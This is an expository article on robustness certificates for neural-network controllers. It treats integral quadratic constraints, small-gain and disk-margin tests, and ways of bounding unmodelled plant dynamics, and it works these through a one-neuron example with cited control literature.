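# Certifying neural-network controllers against unmodelled dynamics, time delays and slope-restricted nonlinearities

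## What a robustness certificate for a learned controller states

A feedback controller measures the state of a physical system (the plant), computes a command and sends it to an actuator, usually many times a second. The plant may be a car, a drone or a chemical reactor. Its state is the list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and temperatures, that together with the command determines what it does next. In a neural-network controller, a trained network computes the command. The network is usually trained on a mathematical model of the plant, which is never exactly right. A robustness certificate is a computed proof that the network still brings the state to its target on every plant that differs from the model by no more than a stated amount.

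Classical analysis works poorly on neural networks. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, attribute this to the variety of activation functions (the fixed nonlinear functions inside a network) and the number of layers and neurons. A loop with a single neuron avoids these difficulties and is enough to introduce the ideas.

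### A loop that can be solved by hand

Take a plant with one state x and one command u:

dx/dt = x + u

With u = 0 the state grows exponentially, much as a stick balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans. The controller is one neuron:

u = −3 tanh(x)

The function tanh follows its argument near zero and levels off at ±1. Together the two equations give dx/dt = x − 3 tanh(x).

The point x = 0 is an equilibrium, so a state that starts there stays there. Close to it, tanh(x) is nearly x, so dx/dt is nearly −2x and the state decays. Further out, the controller becomes too weak, because its command never exceeds 3 in size while the plant's push away from zero keeps growing with |x|. The ratio tanh(x)/x falls steadily from 1 towards 0 as |x| grows, so 3 tanh(x) = x has exactly one positive solution, at x ≈ 2.98. The state shrinks to zero if |x(0)| is below that value and grows without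 bound if |x(0)| is above it. No controller limited to a force of 3 could bring back a state beyond 3, so the range of starting states this one can bring back to zero is close to the largest possible.

An equilibrium is stable if a small enough push leaves the state close by for ever, and asymptotically stable if the state also returns. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that return:

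R = { x(0) : x(t) → x\* as t → ∞ }

where x\* is the equilibrium. In the example R is the interval from −2.98 to 2.98. With four or forty states nobody can read R off an equation, and Yin and colleagues instead compute an ellipsoid that provably lies inside it. Guarantees for learned controllers are mostly local in this sense; *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) calls a globally stabilising deep network unlikely. Some loops do admit a global proof. The example does not, since its plant is unstable and its controller's output has a ceiling.

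### How the real plant differs

Three kinds of mismatch recur in practice, and each changes the example in its own way.

| Mismatch | Physical instance | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled dynamics | Actuator lag: a motor needs time τ to build up its force a | dx/dt = x + a, with τ da/dt = u − a |
| Time delay | Communication delay: the command arrives T seconds late | dx/dt = x(t) − 3 tanh(x(t − T)) |
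| Slope-restricted nonlinearity | Saturation: the motor delivers at most a force L | dx/dt = x + sat(u), where sat clips u to the range from −L to L |

The lag's present output depends on past commands, while saturation depends only on the current command, and the slope between any two points of its graph lies between 0 and 1. Real loops combine these effects. In a steering example, Yin and colleagues let the front wheels saturate at π/6 radians (30 degrees) and add unknown actuator dynamics whose output may reach a tenth of the size of the saturated command.

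### Pulling the loop apart

Certification begins by sorting the loop into blocks. Everything linear and known goes into one of them. Everything unknown or nonlinear goes outside and exchanges signals with it. Yin and colleagues write the plant in discrete time, with k counting the time steps:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁ q(k) + B₂ u(k)

p(k) = C x(k) + D₁ q(k) + D₂ u(k)

q = Δ(p)

The matrices A, B₁, B₂, C, D₁ and D₂ make up the nominal plant, the known model. The uncertainty block Δ represents everything the model may have wrong. It is an operator that maps the whole history of the signal p to the signal q. For an imperfect actuator, p is the commanded force and q is the difference between the delivered force and p. The model is exact if q is always zero.

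The same surgery works on the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and passes every entry through the activation function. Collect the inputs of all activation functions in one long vector v and their outputs in another, w. Then, with constant matrices N₁ to N₄ and bias vectors b₁ and b₂,

v = N₁ x + N₂ w + b₁,  u = N₃ x + N₄ w + b₂,  w = φ(v)

where φ applies the activation function entry by entry. Nothing has been approximated so far. In the example v = x, w = tanh(v) and u = −3w.

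In an ordinary layered network each layer depends only on earlier ones, so the usual forward pass solves these equations. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, also allow loops inside the network, which requires a separate proof that the equations have exactly one solution. They point out that replacing φ with an uncertainty block gives the classical model of an uncertain plant. The same theory can therefore handle both the activation functions, which are known but awkward to analyse, and the uncertainty Δ, which is not known exactly.

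### Gain and the small-gain test

The crudest useful fact about an unknown block is how much it can amplify. Measure a signal f by the square root of its energy, ‖f‖ = (∫ |f(t)|² dt)^½. The gain of an operator F is the largest ratio of output to input over all nonzero inputs of finite energy:

‖F‖ = sup ‖F(f)‖ / ‖f‖

A feedback loop of two stable blocks G and Δ passes the small-gain test, and is therefore stable, if ‖G‖ · ‖Δ‖ < 1. A signal that travels once round such a loop comes back weaker, so it cannot sustain itself.

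The plant in the example is unstable and has no finite gain, so the test applies only to the closed loop. Near the origin, where u ≈ −3x, an actuator error q gives dx/dt = −2x + q. For a constant q, the state settles at x = q/2, where u = −1.5q. Faster signals produce a smaller response, so the gain from q to u is 1.5. Any stable Δ with gain below 1/1.5 = 2/3 therefore leaves the loop stable near the origin. At that limit, an actuator that delivers only a third of the command gives dx/dt = x − x = 0, and the state no longer decays.

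### Constraints in place of equations

Quadratic constraints keep more of what an engineer knows about a block than a gain bound, which discards most of it. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) describes the main step, which is to remove the block Δ from the equations and keep only an inequality that its input and output must satisfy. Any property that holds for all signals satisfying the inequality then also holds for the real block.

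A quadratic constraint is such an inequality, quadratic in the input v and the output w, that holds at every instant. The standard case is a sector bound, which confines the graph of a function between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β:

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

The function tanh lies in the sector from 0 to 1. If its input v never exceeds r in absolute value, tanh lies in the narrower sector from tanh(r)/r to 1. Yin and colleagues use such local sectors because the global sector is often too coarse.

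Blocks with memory need something looser. A lagging motor keeps pushing for a moment after its command has dropped to zero, so no bound of the form |q(t)| ≤ β|p(t)| can hold at each instant. The accumulated version does hold: if the motor's error has gain at most β, then ∫ (β²p² − q²) dt, taken from the start up to any later time, is never negative. Passing p and q through a chosen linear filter first gives the general form, the integral quadratic constraint or IQC. In discrete time, with r(k) the filter's output and M a symmetric matrix,

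Σ r(k)ᵀ M r(k) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to N

The filter also allows a bound to be tight at some frequencies and loose at others. A block usually satisfies a family of IQCs, and the matrix or filter that selects one is called the multiplier.

An IQC is hard if the sum is non-negative for every N, and soft if only the infinite sum must be. A region-of-attraction proof must show that the state never leaves a region, so it needs the inequality at every intermediate time, when a soft IQC may not hold. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) notes that whether a constraint counts as hard depends on how the analyst splits the multiplier into a filter and a matrix, and that this split is not unique. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) uses soft IQCs because, unlike hard ones,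 they are always available, and adds a lower bound on how negative the sum can become over a finite horizon.

Megretski and Rantzer (1997) gave the framework its present form in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*. In a 1995 technical report of the same title, they credit the Russian control theorist Vladimir Yakubovich with using and naming such constraints in the 1970s. Megretski and Rantzer added a single stability theorem that includes the small-gain test as one choice of multiplier. Seiler, Packard and Balas observe in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that this theorem bounds the loop's gain over every finite horizon, even though its constraints need to hold only over an infinite one.

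### From constraints to a computation

A semidefinite program is an optimisation problem of the form

minimise cᵀy subject to F₀ + y₁F₁ + … + yₙFₙ ⪯ 0

Here the Fᵢ are given symmetric matrices, y is the vector of unknowns, and ⪯ 0 means the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The problem is convex, so every local optimum is also global.

The example shows how stability turns into a problem of this kind. Use V = x² to measure the distance from the target, and consider states with |x| ≤ 1.9, where tanh(x)/x stays above 0.5. Along any trajectory

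dV/dt = 2x(x − 3w) = 2x² − 6xw

which says nothing yet about the sign, because w could be anything. The sector bound says that (w − 0.5x)(x − w) ≥ 0. Adding eight times this non-negative quantity gives

dV/dt ≤ −2x² + 6xw − 8w²

The right-hand side is negative unless x and w are both zero, so V falls and the state stays in the interval and converges. The multiplier in this example is 8. With more states, a solver searches for the multipliers and the matrix P in V = xᵀPx at the same time. The network's weights stay fixed during this search. Calafiore and El Ghaoui note that searching jointly over the weights and P is no longer a convex problem.

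By the same calculation, a suitable multiplier exists for |x| ≤ r whenever tanh(r)/r > 1/3, which holds for r below 2.98. The test adds no conservatism for this loop, which is rare.

### The certificate as an implication

Every certificate of this type has the same logical form:

If the real plant is the nominal plant joined to some Δ in the described set, and the starting state lies in the certified region, then the state converges to the equilibrium.

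The region has to serve all admissible blocks at once. The robust region of attraction contains only those starting states from which the loop converges for every Δ in the set S:

R_robust = { x(0) : x(t) → x\* for all Δ in S }

If the actuator in the example delivers between 90% and 110% of the commanded force, the 90% case determines the certified region. The region's boundary shrinks from 2.98 to 2.67, the positive solution of 2.7 tanh(x) = x. The certificate does not cover an actuator at 85% or a start at 2.8.

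In the IF part, Yin and colleagues also assume that the origin is an equilibrium for every admissible Δ and that any internal state of Δ starts at zero. A motor that is already moving at the start violates the second assumption.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) build the outer implication from two smaller ones that apply at each time step. If the signals satisfy the quadratic constraint and the state is in the region, the next state is in the region too. Under the same conditions, a stored quantity V rises by no more than a stated function of the outside disturbance and the loop's output. Chaining the steps gives a guarantee for all future time that covers outside disturbances, such as gusts and bumps, as well as model error.

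### What a failed test means

If the solver finds no certificate, the loop may still be stable. The example shows this when the global sector from 0 to 1 replaces the local one. The global sector contains tanh, but it also contains the zero function, which corresponds to a controller that always outputs zero. With that controller the state diverges, so no certificate exists for any region, however small. The actual loop still converges from everywhere inside 2.98.

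Megretski and Rantzer compare stability tests on a loop with a saturating actuator and feedback gain k. The circle criterion, which uses little more than a sector bound, certifies stability for k below 8.12. The Popov criterion adds a constraint and raises the limit to 8.90. Zames-Falb constraints, which also use the fact that saturation is monotone and odd, certify every positive k. The loop is therefore stable at k = 10, even though the circle criterion fails there. When they add an unknown delay, the small-gain test certifies only k below 1.37, partly because it doesn't use any limit on the delay.

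Megretski and Rantzer remark that if no non-negative combination of the chosen constraints proves stability, then some operator satisfies all of them and destabilises the loop. A failed test therefore shows that the described set contains a destabilising plant, but not whether the real plant is that one. The usual remedy is to describe the block more precisely. Junnarkar and colleagues go further by keeping quadratic constraints only for Δ. They check everything known exactly, including the network, with α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds a function by splitting its domain into ever smaller pieces. They report certified regions up to 78 times larger than those of a semidefinite test, but their method trains the controller along with the certificate, so the improvement may not come from the sharper check alone.

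### Why simulation does not settle the matter

An alternative to a certificate is to draw many plants at random from the described set, simulate each one and check whether it converges. Yin and colleagues grant that such Monte Carlo simulations can be used to investigate stability, but the simulations give no formal guarantee. Rantzer, in *Scalable Robustness Analysis Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, illustrates this with a servo motor subject to friction and delay. He plots a cross for every stable simulation, then asks whether the system is also stable between the crosses.

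Even in the one-neuron loop, a set of simulations can miss a failure. Suppose the actuator's strength can be anywhere between 97% and 103% of nominal, and the state starts at x(0) = 2.9. The state diverges whenever the strength is below about 97.25%, which is about 4% of the range. Ten simulations with strengths drawn uniformly at random from the range would all converge about 65% of the time.

More runs would find the fault here, and so would one run at the weakest setting, because a single number describes the mismatch and the worst case is at the end of its range. A set defined by a gain bound has no such endpoint to test, because it contains lags of every order, resonances at every frequency and blocks that change over time. Testing every constant value of a coefficient would not be enough either, since a loop that is stable for each value can still become unstable when the coefficient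 varies. A simulation also stops after a finite time, so it cannot prove convergence in the limit.

A single simulation that genuinely diverges refutes the claim for the whole set. Engineers therefore use certificates to find a region of starting states that is proven safe, and failing simulations to find starting states that are unsafe. The true boundary lies somewhere between the two.

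## How to model dynamics that the plant model leaves out

Omitted dynamics hardly affect the response to slow signals but can dominate the response to fast ones. For example, a motor with a 10-millisecond lag follows a command that changes once a minute almost perfectly, but barely responds to one that oscillates a thousand times a second. Engineers therefore describe the model's error as a function of frequency, because a single number for its size would not capture this difference.

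Transfer functions can model the dynamics that the plant model leaves out. If the input to a stable linear block is a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second, the output settles to a sine wave of the same frequency. The block's transfer function G(s), evaluated at s = jω with j = √−1, is a complex number whose magnitude is the amplification and whose angle is the phase shift. The block's gain, written ‖G‖∞, is the peak of |G(jω)| over all frequencies. Replacing d/dt by s in a differential equation gives the transfer function. For example, the plant dx/dt = x + u has G(s) = 1/(s − 1).

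Near the origin the one-neuron controller is u = −3x, a constant gain K = 3 in negative feedback. Three functions describe the loop:

L = GK = 3/(s − 1), the loop transfer function

S = 1/(1 + L) = (s − 1)/(s + 2), the sensitivity

T = L/(1 + L) = 3/(s + 2), the complementary sensitivity

An actuator error q changes the command by −Tq. The peak of |T| is 3/2, at ω = 0, which is why the small-gain calculation above limited actuator errors to 2/3.

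### Additive and multiplicative errors

Let G̃ be the real plant. The two standard models of its distance from G are

additive: G̃ = G + WΔ

multiplicative: G̃ = G(1 + WΔ)

The block Δ is unknown, stable and of gain below one. The frequency weight W is a known transfer function, and |W(jω)| is the largest error the engineer expects at frequency ω. In the multiplicative model it is a fraction of the plant's own response, so |W| = 0.1 means an error of up to 10%. If the nominal loop is stable, the small-gain test becomes

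multiplicative: ‖WT‖∞ ≤ 1

additive: ‖WKS‖∞ ≤ 1

NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, proves that the multiplicative condition is both necessary and sufficient when Δ is linear and does not change over time. If |WT| exceeds one at some frequency, a Δ made of a gain followed by a delay is enough to return a sine wave of that frequency at full strength and in step with itself. The proof produces a specific plant for which stability fails, which an engineer can put into a detailed nonlinear simulation.

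For an unstable plant, the choice between an additive and a multiplicative model matters because Δ has to be stable. With an actuator lag 1/(τs + 1) in front of the example plant, the difference G̃ − G still contains the unstable factor 1/(s − 1), so no stable additive error can represent it. The ratio G̃/G is 1/(τs + 1), which is stable, so the multiplicative model fits.

Additive errors suit a path that runs parallel to the plant. Suppose the sensor also picks up a structural vibration that the command excites:

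ε ω₀² / (s² + 2ζω₀s + ω₀²)

where ω₀ is the frequency of the vibration, ε its size for slow commands and ζ = 0.01 its damping ratio. At resonance the vibration is about 50 times larger than ε. In the example |KS| never exceeds 3, so the test passes whenever 3 · 50 · ε < 1, or ε below 0.0067. This limit is cautious for the vibration alone, whose phase leaves the loop stable even at ε = 0.1. A delay of a quarter of the vibration's period removes that protection, and the loop can then fail just above 0.0067.

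### Why the bound needs a frequency weight

A flat weight, W = β at every frequency, is the simplest choice. In the example the test then requires β below 2/3. The relative error of a neglected lag is

1/(τs + 1) − 1 = −τs/(τs + 1)

Its magnitude is nearly zero at low frequency and tends to 1 at high frequency, however small τ is, so a flat bound below 2/3 excludes every lag.

The loop itself tolerates lags well. Its T falls off as 3/ω, so fast errors hardly return to the command, and an error of 100% does no harm there. Taking the lag's own error as the weight, W = τs/(τs + 1), brings this into the test:

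|W(jω) T(jω)| = 3τω / √((1 + τ²ω²)(4 + ω²))

The peak lies at ω = √(2/τ) and equals 3τ/(1 + 2τ). It is below 1 exactly when τ is below 1 second.

The direct calculation gives the same limit. With the lag included, the loop's characteristic equation is τs² + (1 − τ)s + 2 = 0, so the state decays only if τ < 1. At τ = 1 the state oscillates without decaying at √2 radians per second, the frequency at which |WT| peaks. The weighted set contains errors of every phase, and the two limits agree because the lag has the worst phase at this frequency. The vibration did not have the worst phase at the worst frequency, so its limit was stricter than necessary.

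The steering example of Yin and colleagues uses the same bound of 0.1 at all frequencies. With their model's time step of 0.02 seconds, this bound allows only actuator lags that almost vanish within one step. It covers a 10% error in steering strength but not a slow steering motor.

Weights usually rise with frequency because plant models become less accurate at higher frequencies. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) plots measured responses of many hard disk drives against a low-order design model. The curves agree up to 2 or 3 radians per second, on a frequency axis that the manufacturer rescaled, and scatter in both gain and phase above that. Engineers derive W from measurements like these.

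A weight that rises with frequency also limits the controller's bandwidth. A NASA lecture uses the plant 5/(s + 2) and a weight that starts at 10% and passes 100% near 20 radians per second. A controller with a bandwidth of 6 radians per second gives ‖WT‖∞ = 0.3, so it tolerates errors 3.3 times as large as those specified. A controller with a bandwidth of 30 radians per second gives 1.4 and fails. The two controllers tolerate seemingly generous pure phase shifts of 91° and 76° respectively, but the lecture constructs a first-order Δ of gain 0.70 that makes the loop with the faster controller oscillate at 199 radians per second.

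Adaptive control had the same problem in the 1980s. Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains while they run, and several schemes had correct stability proofs that assumed a plant of known structure. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and colleagues tested such schemes on a plant that violated this assumption, 2/(s + 1) multiplied by 229/(s² + 30s + 229), where the second factor adds a fast, well-damped pair of modes. With a fixed feedback gain, the loop is stable up to a gain of about 17. In their simulations, sinusoidal reference signals and persistent disturbances drove the adapted gain past this limit, and the loop became unstable.

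### Which operators Δ may be

The exactness result above is for a linear time-invariant (LTI) Δ, whose response to a signal doesn't depend on when the signal arrives. A gain bound can also describe time-varying or nonlinear blocks. The valid multipliers depend on which of these classes the block belongs to. In the table, p is the block's input, q is its output, and M₀ = diag(β², −1), which gives the expression β²p² − q².

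| Class of Δ | What the bound β limits | Valid multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear time-invariant, gain at most β | Energy at each frequency | X(ω)M₀ for any X(ω) ≥ 0 |
| Linear time-varying, gain at most β | Total energy | λM₀ for any constant λ ≥ 0 |
| Nonlinear with memory, gain at most β | Total energy | λM₀ for any constant λ ≥ 0 |
| Memoryless factor, q(t) = δ(t)p(t), δ(t) between −β and β | Size at each instant | λ(t)M₀ for any λ(t) ≥ 0 |

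The constant multiplier is called static, and *Trajectory-based Robustness Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (2023) uses it for any Δ with gain at most β. The frequency-dependent multiplier is called dynamic because it needs a filter. It is valid for an LTI block because filtering before the block has the same effect as filtering after it, as *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* points out. *Finite Horizon Robustness Analysis of LTV Systems Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) identifies the dynamic multiplier with the D-scales of structured singular value (μ) analysis, an older method for linear loops with several uncertain blocks. The same paper lets the matrix vary with time, which helps with time-varying real parameters.

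With one Δ in an otherwise linear loop, a static multiplier is no more conservative than a frequency-dependent multiplier X(ω), because X(ω) multiplies the whole inequality at each frequency and cancels. A static multiplier can be more conservative only when there are two or more blocks.

Suppose a signal travels around a loop through a low-pass filter 2/(s + 1), an unknown block Δ₁, a high-pass filter 2s/(s + 1) and an unknown block Δ₂. Both unknown blocks have gain at most β. Each filter has a peak gain of 2, the low-pass filter for slow signals and the high-pass filter for fast ones. If the unknown blocks are LTI, they don't change the frequency of a sine wave, and at any single frequency the two filters together amplify it by at most 2. The loop is therefore stable if 2β² < 1, or β < 0.71. An analysis with static multipliers uses only the peak gain of each filter, so it requires 4β² <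 1, or β < 0.5.

The lower limit, 0.5, is correct for the larger class. Suppose both blocks multiply the signal by β and flip its sign at the same moments, many times a second. Then Δ₁ turns a slow signal into a fast one, the high-pass filter doubles it, and Δ₂ turns it back into a slow one. If β exceeds 0.5, the signal grows each time it goes around the loop. An engineer who knows that the omitted dynamics are linear and time-invariant but uses the lower limit gives up the range from 0.5 to 0.71 to guard against actuators that switch sign in this way.

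Each activation function is a block, so a loop with a neural network always has several. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, nevertheless use static multipliers for both Δ and the activation functions, to keep the method simple and the computation tractable. They note that dynamic filters would restrict Δ to LTI dynamics. Their certificates are sound for LTI errors, but a network may fail their test even if the loop would remain stable under every LTI error of the stated size.

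A dynamic multiplier adds the states of its filter to those of the plant, so the matrix P grows and the semidefinite program takes longer to solve. For a region-of-attraction proof, the multiplier must also work over finite horizons. In *A Dynamic S-Procedure for Dynamic Uncertainties*, Holicki and Scherer (2022) construct suitable constraints for several types of dynamic uncertainty by adding a terminal cost, a correction that depends on the state at the end of the horizon.

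### Bounds that hold at every instant

Some certificates use a stricter condition on Δ, with v now its input and w its output:

|w(t)| ≤ α|v(t)| at every time t

The inequality excludes all lags and delays, even though it looks like a gain bound. A motor that lags, or that receives its command late, still pushes after its command drops to zero, and no value of α can then make the inequality hold.

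In their 2026 work on adversarial training, Junnarkar and colleagues apply a bound of this kind with α = 0.25 to the torque on an inverted pendulum. The bound covers actuator strengths from 75% to 125% of nominal, whether constant or varying, and memoryless distortions of the same size. For one fixed controller, the semidefinite test certifies an area of 0.80 in the plane of angle and angular velocity, while α,β-CROWN certifies 6.0. Training the controller and certificate together raises the area to 8.1. None of these regions is guaranteed under even a slight actuator lag, so they are not comparable with regions from a test that uses an integral bound. Junnarkar and colleagues leave the extension to integral quadratic constraints to future work.

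An inequality that holds at every instant also holds when summed over time, so a certificate for the integral bound also covers the instantaneous one, but not vice versa.

### Gain, phase and disk margins

Control engineers traditionally express robustness as two safety factors. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's gain can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. The phase margin is the largest phase shift that the loop tolerates. According to Seiler and colleagues, typical requirements are a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of 2) and a phase margin of 45°.

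Junnarkar and colleagues (2024) report that US Federal Aviation Administration regulations include these margins. They suit a regulator because an engineer can read both off the loop's frequency response without listing every effect that the model omits, and because both have a physical meaning. The gain margin allows for an actuator that is stronger or weaker than expected, and the phase margin allows for late signals, such as those from a slow onboard processor.

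Each margin, however, measures tolerance to a change in gain or phase alone, while real plants differ from the model in both at once. Seiler and colleagues analyse the loop 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), which tolerates a gain increase by a factor of 3.6 or a phase shift of 29°, but becomes unstable when a 23% gain increase is combined with a 23° lag. Training a neural network is automated design over a rich class of controllers, which they warn can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes.

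The disk margin allows for both changes at once. It multiplies the loop by a complex factor f from the set

D(α, σ) = { f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with δ complex and |δ| < α }

The number α sets the size of the disk, and the skew σ shifts it towards gain increases (σ > 0) or decreases (σ < 0). For a chosen σ, the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable:

α_max = 1 / ‖S + ½(σ − 1)‖∞

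With α = α_max, the disk guarantees stability for all pure gain changes between

γ_min = (2 − α(1 − σ)) / (2 + α(1 + σ)) and γ_max = (2 + α(1 − σ)) / (2 − α(1 + σ))

and for all pure phase shifts up to φ, where

cos φ = (1 + γ_min γ_max) / (γ_min + γ_max)

In the one-neuron example with σ = 0 (the symmetric case), S − ½ = (s − 4)/(2(s + 2)). Its magnitude has a peak of 1 at ω = 0, so the symmetric disk margin is 1.

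| Skew σ | α_max | Guaranteed gain range | Guaranteed phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 to 5/3 | 39° |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 3 | 53° |
| +1 | 1 | 1/2 upwards | 60° |
| Exact limits, one change at a time | | above 1/3 | 70.5° |

The row for σ = −1 repeats the flat multiplicative bound, because f is then 1 + δ. No disk reaches the exact limits in both columns, but each also covers combined changes in gain and phase. For example, with σ = 0, the loop tolerates a doubled gain together with any phase shift up to 41°.

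Like a flat bound, a disk margin of 1 doesn't cover an actuator lag, because 1/(τs + 1) shrinks towards zero as the frequency rises. It leaves the disk once its magnitude has fallen to about 0.65. Seiler and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the margin at each frequency, 1/|S(jω) + ½(σ − 1)|. In the example, the symmetric margin (σ = 0) rises from 1 to 2 with frequency and allows lags of up to 0.58 seconds. With σ = −1, the margin allows the full 1 second.

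All these numbers come from the linearised loop. To extend the definition to neural networks, Junnarkar and colleagues replace δ with any operator of gain below α and require the network to stabilise every resulting plant. The one-neuron controller can meet this requirement only locally, and its region of attraction shrinks as the actuator gets weaker. At half strength, which is inside the symmetric disk, only states within 1.29 of the target return to it, compared with 2.98 at full strength.

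For plants with several actuators, NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) warns that testing one channel at a time, with the others at their nominal values, can give an overly optimistic result. In the companion lecture on unstructured uncertainty, NASA analyses a simplified spinning satellite with two inputs and finds that, if the errors may also couple one input to the other, stability is guaranteed only for errors with gain below 0.0995, or about 10%.

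### When the unknown is a number

Sometimes the equations are right and only coefficients such as a mass, length or stiffness are uncertain. An interval of values can represent an uncertain coefficient, but it can't represent unmodelled dynamics such as an actuator lag, because these add states to the plant.

A multiplicative error also does not always represent an uncertain coefficient. If the example plant is really dx/dt = (1 + δ)x + u with δ constant, its unstable pole moves from 1 to 1 + δ, and the ratio G̃/G is unstable when 1 + δ is positive and δ is not zero. Using x as the block's input instead solves the problem. Then p = x, q = δx, and q is added to dx/dt. The gain from q to x is 1/2, so the small-gain test allows any δ between −2 and 2. The upper limit is exact, but the lower one is an artefact, because a negative δ makes the plant easier to stabilise. The gain bound does not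 use the fact that δ is a real number with a known sign.

In *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, Zhang and Xu consider a discrete-time plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) in which every entry of A and B lies in a known interval. They rewrite the stability condition to be linear in A and B, so if it holds at every corner of the box of possible matrices, it holds throughout the box. A plant with n states and m inputs has up to 2^(n(n+m)) corners, which is 64 for two states and one input and about 10¹⁶ for six states and three inputs.

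Zhang and Xu derive three weaker conditions that don't require checking the corners, and prove that either all three can be satisfied or none can. On three carts joined by springs and dampers, the corner test took 673 seconds. The fastest alternative took 0.17 seconds and certified a region less than 1% smaller. With four carts, the corner test didn't finish within three hours, while the fastest alternative took 0.32 seconds.

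The box is often larger than the engineer's uncertainty. In the pendulum example, one unknown length affects several entries of A and B, but the intervals let those entries vary independently. The proof also uses one matrix P for the whole box, so it covers coefficients that change at every time step, which is a stronger guarantee than a fixed but unknown length requires.

Junnarkar and colleagues list multiplication by a matrix from a polytope, a set spanned by finitely many corners, as something quadratic constraints can describe. One analysis can therefore include both parametric and dynamic uncertainty, which makes the need for IQC descriptions less of a limitation than Zhang and Xu suggest when they criticize earlier work for it. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) treats the frequency and damping of lightly damped vibration modes as uncertain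 real numbers, and combines parametric with dynamic uncertainty in another example. An engineer who roughly knows a structure's first vibration mode can give its frequency and damping as intervals and cover the higher modes with a weighted Δ.

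## How to bound the unmodelled dynamics from tests and data

The small-gain test needs a weight W that bounds the real plant's unmodelled dynamics, and finding one is usually the hardest practical step in certification. A finite set of experiments can disprove a proposed bound, but proving one also requires an assumption about how the plant responds to untested inputs.

If the omitted dynamics amplify even one test input by more than β, their gain exceeds β and the bound is refuted. Experiments with less amplification, however many, don't prove the bound, because an untested input could be amplified more. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, therefore call the usual name for such checks misleading: "strictly speaking it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it".

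An impulse response shows what the missing assumption has to supply. It is the sequence g₀, g₁, g₂, … that a linear time-invariant block puts out after a single unit pulse, and the sum of all |g_k| is an upper bound on the block's gain. Suppose a test records the first 50 terms, and the engineer knows that |g_k| ≤ 0.9^k. The missing terms then add at most

0.9⁵⁰ + 0.9⁵¹ + … = 0.9⁵⁰ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.052

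to the gain. Without a decay rate the tail has no limit. A block whose output stays at zero for 50 steps and then jumps to 1,000 produces the same record as a block that does nothing.

The tail depends strongly on the assumed decay rate. With 0.95^k it is 1.54, thirty times as large, and with 0.99^k it is about 60. An engineer can assume a maximum order instead of a decay rate. If the block has at most n states, noise-free measurements of its first 2n + 1 terms determine all the later ones.

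Engineers use six procedures to get from evidence to a bound, often several of them on the same plant.

| Procedure | Input | Computation | Assumption | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical reasoning | Data sheets and component models | Largest error over the stated ranges | The list of omitted components is complete | A weight at every frequency |
| Frequency-response tests | Responses of several units at chosen frequencies | Smallest circle around the responses | No sharp peak lies between test frequencies | A disk at each test frequency |
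| Residual modelling | A record of inputs and outputs | A second model, fitted to the prediction errors | A noise distribution and a decay rate or order | A gain bound at a stated confidence |
| Set membership | A record and a hard noise limit | All models that fit the record | The noise limit and the model order are right | A set of plants |
| Model validation | A record and a proposed uncertain model | The smallest Δ and noise that explain the record | Noise does not depend on the input | A refutation, or a lower limit on Δ |
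| Gain estimation | Repeated experiments with chosen inputs | A search for the most amplified input | A response length and a noise distribution | One number for the gain |

### Physical reasoning about omitted components

Sometimes the weight follows from a data sheet. Suppose the motor in the one-neuron loop has a time constant of at most τ = 0.05 seconds and a strength within δ = 10% of nominal. Its relative error is

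(1 + δ)/(τs + 1) − 1 = (δ − τs)/(τs + 1)

with magnitude √((δ² + τ²ω²)/(1 + τ²ω²)). This grows with both |δ| and τ, so the worst motor sits at the limits of both ranges, and the weight W = (0.05s + 0.1)/(0.05s + 1) has exactly its magnitude. In the example |WT| peaks at 0.15, so near the origin the loop tolerates errors more than six times as large.

The bound requires no tests and holds at every frequency, but only for the components on the list. If the list omits a flexible coupling between the motor and the load, the weight does not cover it. Measurements are mainly useful for finding such omissions.

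### Frequency-response tests

An engineer can measure the plant's frequency response with one sine wave at a time. Repeating this on other units and in other conditions gives a set of points in the complex plane at each frequency. *Data-Driven Uncertainty Modeling for Robust Feedback Active Noise Control in Headphones* (2025) uses the smallest circle that encloses these points. The circle's centre is the nominal response, and the radius divided by the centre's magnitude is the multiplicative bound |W|.

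The disk is larger than necessary when the measured points do not fill a circle. In one plot of the headphone measurements, no response has a negative real part, but the disk includes such responses. This only makes the certificate more conservative. The bound is unsafe if the responses of untested units, or responses at frequencies between the test points, fall outside the disk.

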